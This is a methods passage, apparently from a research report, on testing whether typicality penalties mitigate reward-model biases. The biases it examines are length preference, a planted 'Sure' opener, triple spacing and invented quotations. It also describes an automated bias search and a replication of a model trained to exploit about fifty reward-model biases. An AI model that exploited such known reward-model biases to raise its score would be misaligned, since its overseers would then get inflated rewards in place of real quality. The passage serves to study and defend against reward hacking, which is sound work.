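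Another useful measurement is how often the penalty changes the selected answer. If it changes the choice on only 2 per cent of questions, finding no effect on length is weak evidence of what a stronger penalty would do.

A fall in length drift is hard to interpret by itself, because a higher mixing weight weakens every preference in the reward-model score. A regression within each question can separate this general weakening from a specific effect on length:

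adjusted score = a · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + c · (length in hundreds of tokens) + constant for the question

The ratio c/a divides the points a reward model gives for 100 extra tokens (c) by the points it gives for a correct answer (a). If c is 3 and a is 2, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the model's score by 0.2 changes the points to 0.6 and 0.4, but the ratio is still 1.5. The ratio changes only if the penalty responds to length or correctness. A study should report both coefficients, because the ratio is unstable when a is close to zero. This is a real risk with DeBERTa, which performed at chance when right and wrong answers had similar lengths.

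The next measurement is the correlation between α and length, computed within each question and then averaged across questions. A positive value means longer answers tend to receive larger penalties. A value near zero could mean that the penalty doesn't depend on length, or that it is equally high for very short and very long answers because both are unusual, so the two effects cancel. Plotting the average α for each band of lengths would show which is true.

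Finally, the researcher pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, written in the same format. In one group the right answer is longer, in another the lengths match within 5 per cent, and in the third the right answer is shorter. If the reward model is biased towards length, its accuracy should fall from the first group to the third. RM-Bench uses a similar design but varies style instead of length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, its top-ranked reward model averaged 70.1 per cent, but was right on 89.0 per cent of pairs when style favoured the better answer, 74.7 per cent when style was equal and only 46.6 per cent when style favoured the worse one.

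### Changing only the length

These measurements are all correlational. Rewriting answers gives stronger evidence because it changes their length while keeping their content as constant as possible, as in the GSM8K triplets.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives a general form of this test. For any attribute, such as the presence of a list, a language model rewrites a response twice, once to include the attribute and once to exclude it. The bias strength is the average difference in score between the two versions. Rewriting both versions avoids comparing human-sounding original text with machine-edited text. Wang and colleagues also use rewriters from three companies, so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result.

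For a typicality penalty, the researcher would measure how the rewrite changes both r and α. Text from another language model may look unusual whatever its length, so the rewriter should also produce a paraphrase of the same length as the original, as a control.

Suppose that lengthening an answer raises r by 0.6 standard deviations and α by 0.1. With a mixing weight of 0.8, the longer answer's lead is

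0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04

which looks like almost complete mitigation. But if a same-length paraphrase also raises α by 0.1 and leaves r alone, the rise in α came from the rewriter's style. The lead due to length is then 0.12. That is one fifth of the original 0.6, which is exactly how much the mixing weight reduces every preference in the score.

### Reversing the reward model's bias

Another intervention keeps the prompts, samples and reference responses but swaps in a reward model with the opposite length bias. If a defence preserves the reward model's bias, outputs should get longer under one model and shorter under the other. A penalty with a length bias of its own should push length in the same direction under both.

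DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B could be paired for a test on AlpacaEval because, among answers to the same prompt, DeBERTa tends to score longer ones higher and AllenAI-Llama-8B tends to score shorter ones slightly higher. However, AllenAI-Llama-8B's length preference is weak, and the two reward models also differ in size, training data and accuracy. Each would also need its own predictor.

A cleaner version uses one reward model and adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per token. The hidden states, and therefore the penalties, stay exactly the same. Let D₊ be the length drift with the added preference for long answers and D₋ the drift with the added preference for short ones. If the effects are roughly additive, then

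effect of the added bias = (D₊ − D₋) / 2

effect of everything else = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

Suppose that without a penalty, output length drifts by +40 tokens under a preference for long answers and by −40 under a preference for short ones, and that with a penalty the drifts are +30 and −50. The effect of the added bias is half the difference between the two drifts, which is 40 tokens in both cases, so the penalty did not reduce it and only made all outputs 10 tokens shorter. A test that used only the preference for long answers would have shown a fall from 40 to 30 and wrongly suggested partial mitigation.

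### Changing the reference and the features

To test the reference responses, the researcher samples several answers to each training question and trains one predictor on the shortest and another on the longest. Both sets cover the same questions and are matched for correctness, so that they don't differ in difficulty or quality. According to the drift formulas, a penalty that responds to length will pull outputs towards the reference length. If both predictors produce the same drift, the penalty probably isn't restraining length at all.

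Comparing three versions of the penalty would show whether its effect on length comes from what the reward model represents. One version uses the original features, one uses those features with the length direction removed, and one uses features from a random network. The researcher must compute the length direction at the layer the penalty uses and leave the score unchanged. If length drift increases after the removal, the original penalty was limiting length, and if it decreases, the penalty was promoting length.

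If removing length from the features changes nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the penalty may never have responded to length or the removal may have been incomplete. Training a new classifier to detect length in the edited features would help distinguish these explanations. The random network tests a different point, since its outputs also depend on the text and may vary with length even without training on preferences.

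### Planting a known bias

A planted bias has a known size and cause, so researchers can check directly whether a defence removes it. Zhang and colleagues planted a formatting bias through training pairs but did not test a typicality penalty.

The simplest method is to add a fixed bonus to the score of any response with an attribute that text matching can detect. Wang and colleagues tested their search method this way, using section headers, lists, and opening words such as "Sure" as the attributes. The same approach could test the central claim that typicality penalties remove off-distribution errors but not in-distribution biases.

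Suppose 10 per cent of the sampled answers to each question open with "Sure", and the bonus is the same throughout. The researcher trains three predictors, each on a different set of reference responses, in which 0, 10 and 50 per cent open that way. In theory, the penalty should reduce the share of selected answers that open with "Sure" when no reference responses do, and have little effect when half do. If the share stays high in all three cases, the features may barely capture the opening.

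The attribute must be common enough in the sampled pool for the bonus to affect which answer is selected. If only 1 per cent of answers had it, a set of 16 would include one about 15 per cent of the time, and a defence could appear to work because there was nothing to remove.

A bonus added outside the network does not change the hidden states. A bias learned from preference pairs may also change the features and therefore the penalty, so the researcher should repeat the test with a reward model trained on preference pairs that contain a planted bias.

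The test is more convincing if the defence's evaluators don't know which bias their colleagues planted. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, set a precedent for testing against a known list of biases with some held back. They trained a language model to exploit about fifty documented reward-model biases, then left five of them out of the later preference training. They found that this training increased exploitation of those five too. Their release cannot test a typicality penalty directly, because the planted behaviour is in the language model, not in a reward model.

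### What each test should show

The table gives the expected results for a reward model that favours long answers. "Preservation" means the length bias survives with about the same drift, and "amplification" means drift grows. "Overcorrection" means the defence makes outputs too short and lowers true reward. Score leads are relative to the lead that correct answers get, so a general weakening of the reward model does not count as mitigation.

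| Test | Mitigation | Preservation | Amplification | Overcorrection | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length drift | Falls to the deserved amount | Changes little | Grows | Falls below the deserved amount | Falls |
| Accuracy | Rises | Same or rises | Same or rises | Falls | Same or falls |
| Correlation of penalty with length | Positive | Near zero | Near zero or negative | Strongly positive | Positive |
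| Accuracy gap between longer and shorter right answers | Closes | Remains | Remains or widens | Reverses | Closes |
| Lead of the longer rewrite | Near zero | Unchanged | Unchanged or larger | Negative | Near zero |
| Effect of equal and opposite added biases | Near zero | Unchanged | Unchanged or larger | Small, with both drifts negative | Near zero |
| Longer reference responses | Outputs lengthen | No change | Outputs lengthen if the reference is the cause | Outputs recover some length | Outputs lengthen |
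| Length removed from the features | Drift returns | No change | Drift falls if the features are the cause | Outputs recover some length | Drift returns |
| Planted phrase | Loses its advantage | Keeps its advantage | Appears more often | Rarer than in unselected answers | Loses its advantage |
| Other tracked features | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable | At least one changes |

Mitigation and substitution give the same result on every test of length. In practice, the two theorems mean that only accuracy and the other tracked features can distinguish them. Accuracy can rise under mitigation, preservation or amplification, so the published gains from caution are compatible with all three.

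### Results that would stay ambiguous

A penalty could make outputs both shorter and more accurate just by rejecting answers that hit the token limit or lack the required ending. Repeating the selection with only complete, correctly formatted answers in the pool would test this. If the improvement disappears, the penalty was mainly filtering out incomplete or incorrectly formatted answers.

A fall in accuracy while the tracked features stay stable could be overcorrection or substitution onto an untracked feature. In Lamparth and colleagues' test of post-hoc calibration, two reward models selected worse AlpacaEval answers after being calibrated. They could not say whether this was overcorrection or substitution, because they had not measured other features.

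They suggest applying the correction at partial strength to narrow down the cause of overcorrection. If some intermediate strength improves the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction may have removed useful information along with the bias. The grid of mixing weights gives a similar curve for caution, but it is harder to interpret because changing the weight alters the influence of both the reward model and the penalty.

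Open-ended prompts add uncertainty about the true reward. AlpacaEval's win rate is supposed to adjust for length, but Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which a model's adjusted win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent when only the length it was told to write changed. A defence that alters length could therefore gain or lose several points without any change in quality. It would be safer to compare answers of similar length and to use a judge that does not share the reward model's training data.

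The results may also hold for only one language model, as the four-row example showed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two models from different families. If a penalty reduces the bias with one model and preserves it with the other, its effect depends on the pairing, and averaging the two results would hide this.

### How many prompts are enough

Length varies so much that small experiments can easily miss a real drift. The natural unit is the prompt. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the length of the answer selected without the penalty from the length of the answer selected with it. To detect an average difference of d tokens, when these paired differences have a standard deviation of s, the required number of prompts is about

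n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With s = 120 and d = 10, this gives about 1,130 prompts. Detecting a 5-token drift would take four times as many. With only 100 prompts, as in Yu and colleagues' comparison of layers, the test could reliably detect only drifts of about 34 tokens or more. The value of 120 is illustrative, and a pilot run should supply the real one.

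Sampling more answers per prompt does not replace sampling more prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general.

If the penalty changes whether the selected answer is right on 10 per cent of questions, detecting a net accuracy gain of 2 percentage points takes about 1,950 questions.

Testing many features increases the risk of false alarms. With ten independent features and no real changes, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one appears to have changed at the 5 per cent significance level. Lamparth and colleagues accept this in their scheme because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. Dividing the threshold by ten keeps the overall risk near 5 per cent, but raises the number of prompts needed in the length example from 1,130 to about 1,920.

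A non-significant result from a small test is not enough to show that the penalty had no effect on length. With 1,130 prompts, the 95 per cent interval extends about 7 tokens either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out average changes larger than that but not smaller ones.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

The list of features to track is the weakest part of any such protocol, since a researcher will include only known biases. Wang and colleagues automate the search for other biases with a method that needs only the reward model's scores, not its internal features.

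1. Choose a topic, such as requests for help with Python errors, and have a language model write many user prompts about it.
2. Sample responses from several language models and score them with the reward model.
3. Show the responses and scores to a language model, which proposes attributes that seem more common in high-scoring responses.
4. Test each attribute with paired rewrites. Record how much the reward model favours the version with the attribute, and how often an AI judge prefers that version.
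5. Keep the attributes with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge, ask a language model for variations on them, and repeat.
6. Test the survivors on new prompts with three rewriters, then check them by hand.

An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model favours it on average and the judge prefers it less than half the time. The instructions in step 3 don't mention biases, because doing so could lead the language model to repeat ones described in its training data.

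Wang and colleagues applied the method to Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from the GRPO experiment. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidates in seven of them. Ten were statistically significant on a final test set for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search that found it started from one sampled response with a typo and moved from spelling errors to repeated words, both of which the reward model penalised, and then to extra spacing, which it rewarded.

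Wang and colleagues also found a preference for short quotations attributed to a named official in answers about events that never happened, so they tested invented details more generally. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the versions containing them only 15.6 per cent of the time.

A test of typicality penalties could usefully compare triple spacing with invented quotations. Triple spacing is rare in ordinary responses, so a penalty should be able to suppress it if the features register the spacing. An invented quotation reads like ordinary prose and may look no more unusual than a true one, so a penalty may not suppress it. Measuring α on Wang and colleagues' paired rewrites would test both predictions without training a language model.

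The search also showed that biases can depend on the topic. Of seven kinds of formatting, the reward model favoured only bold text across a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides. Researchers should therefore run the search on the kind of prompts they will use to test the defence.

The method can miss biases. In the planted-bias test, the proposal step was most likely to name the right attribute when many responses had it and many did not. It often failed when the attribute was nearly absent or nearly universal, although each condition had only ten trials. The proposal step is therefore best at finding biases that already occur among typical responses, which are the ones a typicality penalty is most likely to preserve. Repeated variation can reach rarer attributes, as it did with triple spacing. Searches with more rounds also appeared to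 do better than a single large round, but Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The search largely excludes length, because the rewriters were told not to change it much. The method also relies on an AI judge, so it cannot find a preference that the judge shares with the reward model. A bias in the scores may also never affect the outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model might not learn some of these behaviours because they are so far from what it normally writes. The search can therefore help identify features to track, but researchers still have to measure each feature's effect on the responses that optimisation selects.
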